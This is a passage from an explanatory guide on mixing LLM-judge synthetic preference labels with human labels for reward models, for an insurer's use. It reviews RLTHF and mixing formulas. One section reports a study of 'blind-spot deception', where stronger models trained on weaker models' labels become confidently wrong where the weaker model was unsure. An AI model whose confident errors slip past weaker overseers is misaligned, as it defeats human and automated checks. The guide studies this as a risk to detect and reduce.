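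The method also chooses which pairs to label, which can expose a bias that was hidden in a random sample. If the judge favours long answers about home insurance and short ones about motor insurance, these errors may cancel in a random sample but not in a batch mostly about home insurance. On votes from a public chatbot arena, across 17 judges, a selection rule that accounted for the judge's deviation reduced the loss from using the fitted rewards by 29.1% compared with a rule that ignored it. Du and colleagues warn that a poor guess about where the judge deviates can reverse this advantage.

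### Sending people the pairs the judge probably got wrong

With limited staff time, it makes sense to send people the pairs that the judge probably labelled wrongly. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find these pairs with a reward model:

1. A general language model labels every pair according to written criteria.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels and computes its margin in favour of each labelled choice. A large margin suggests a correct label, and a small or negative one suggests a mistake.
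3. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative margins, and people label pairs just above that group.
4. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with the pairs that had large margins. The process then repeats.

GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate on HH-RLHF. A reward model trained with this method reached 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs. On summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the pairs. Chatbots trained on the resulting labels won 58.1% and 62.3% of comparisons with their starting models, while chatbots trained on full human labels won 55.7% and 60.2%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method matches full human annotation with 6–7% of the effort.

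These percentages amount to thousands of human labels, about 9,700 for HH-RLHF (6%) and about 6,500 for the summary dataset (7%). The result closest to the insurer's situation is the first round on summaries with a smaller labeller, GPT-4o mini, where about 930 human labels raised accuracy from 74.7% to 78.1%.

Xu and colleagues also altered the human labels before the experiment. Because the datasets contain many errors, they trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed those it disagreed with, 25% in one dataset and 20% in the other. They treated the resulting labels as correct throughout. This probably removed mistakes, since chatbots trained on the altered labels did better than those trained on the originals. But it required every human label in the dataset, and it produced labels that are easy for a reward model to learn. The experiment therefore shows that targeted labelling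 can recover a cleaned set of labels from a small fraction of them, but not that 6% of ordinary, noisy labels would do the same.

The method could also fail on the insurer's payout questions. A reward model trained on the judge's labels would learn to favour guesses, because the judge does so 70% of the time. The judge's wrong labels would then have large margins and look reliable, and the method might automatically reverse the correct ones because their margins would be negative. Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample of the large-margin pairs for a serious mismatch, but a check across all subjects could easily miss a mismatch in a subject that makes up 15% of the data. The insurer should also have staff label some randomly chosen pairs from each subject.

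### Confident errors where the judge was unsure

A model trained on a judge's labels can also be confident where the judge was not. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, trained stronger language models on labels from weaker ones. They measured the share of the stronger model's mistakes in which it was confident and the weaker model was close to undecided. They call these cases "blind-spot deception", although the measure doesn't test for intent to deceive. The share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7% across four training methods and two datasets.

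Across the eight results in a bias–variance analysis, the share correlated most strongly with the variance of the stronger model's confidence (rank correlation 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme case). Part of this correlation is built into the measure. In the settings with the least variance, the standard deviation was about 0.12, so few answers could be the required 0.25 away from an even choice. Variance also didn't fully explain the share, since the setting with the most variance on HH-RLHF had a lower share (7.3%) than another setting (16.2%). Osooli and colleagues used only Llama models and call the correlations exploratory.

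The insurer can reduce this risk by recording the judge's uncertainty. If the judge chooses answer A in six runs out of ten, the training target should be 0.6 instead of 1. After training, the staff can check pairs where the judge was undecided but the adapted reward model scores one answer much higher than the other.

### Choosing the mix

The right amount of synthetic data depends on how biased the judge is. Suppose the insurer averages the staff's rate and the judge's rate without a correction, giving the judge a share $\alpha$ of the weight. If the judge's bias is $b$ and the two rates have sampling variances $V_s$ and $V_g$, the expected squared error is lowest at

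$$\alpha = \frac{V_s}{V_s + V_g + b^2}.$$

The table applies this to 300 human labels and 10,000 judge labels when the staff's true rate is 60%.

| Judge's bias | Best share of the weight for the judge | Value of the 10,000 judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 10,000 human labels |
| 2 points | 65% | 565 human labels |
| 5 points | 24% | 95 human labels |
| 14 points | 4% | 12 human labels |

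Pooling gives the judge's labels 97% of the weight, which is right only if the judge has no bias. 300 human labels are too few to confirm that the bias is small, because with 80% agreement the estimate is uncertain by about 5 points either way. The insurer should start with a low weight on the judge's labels, raise it only if cross-validation on human labels shows an improvement, and use the correction if the judge's bias is clear.

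Experiments also support giving human labels extra weight. Xu and colleagues' full method, which repeats the human labels and leaves out doubtful machine labels, reached 87.7% accuracy on HH-RLHF. Without those two steps, five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%. Pham and colleagues kept the number of human labels at about 1,200 and added synthetic ones. Without the correction, the PickScore peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 synthetic pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. With the correction, it stayed between 21.89 and 21.96, so the extra pairs did no harm but added almost nothing.

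The insurer can also compare the benefit with the time needed to label more pairs. It has 150 labels for training, and in the example about shorter answers, adding the corrected judge labels would make these as useful as about 195 labels, or 245 with the weight tuned. Staff could label the extra 45 to 95 pairs in two to five hours. Unless synthetic comparisons are also needed for another purpose, such as covering a new policy model's drafts, labelling more pairs is simpler and needs no assumptions about the judge.

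The insurer should use synthetic labels only if the best model trained with them beats the one trained on human labels alone in cross-validation. It should also leave them out for any subject on which the judge is wrong more often than right. About 22 of its 150 training pairs concern payouts. A judge that is right on 30% of payout questions would get at least half of those 22 right only about 4% of the time, so the insurer would probably notice the problem. Three labelled pairs are too few for this check, so on a subject with that few, the staff should label more before the insurer uses any of the judge's labels.
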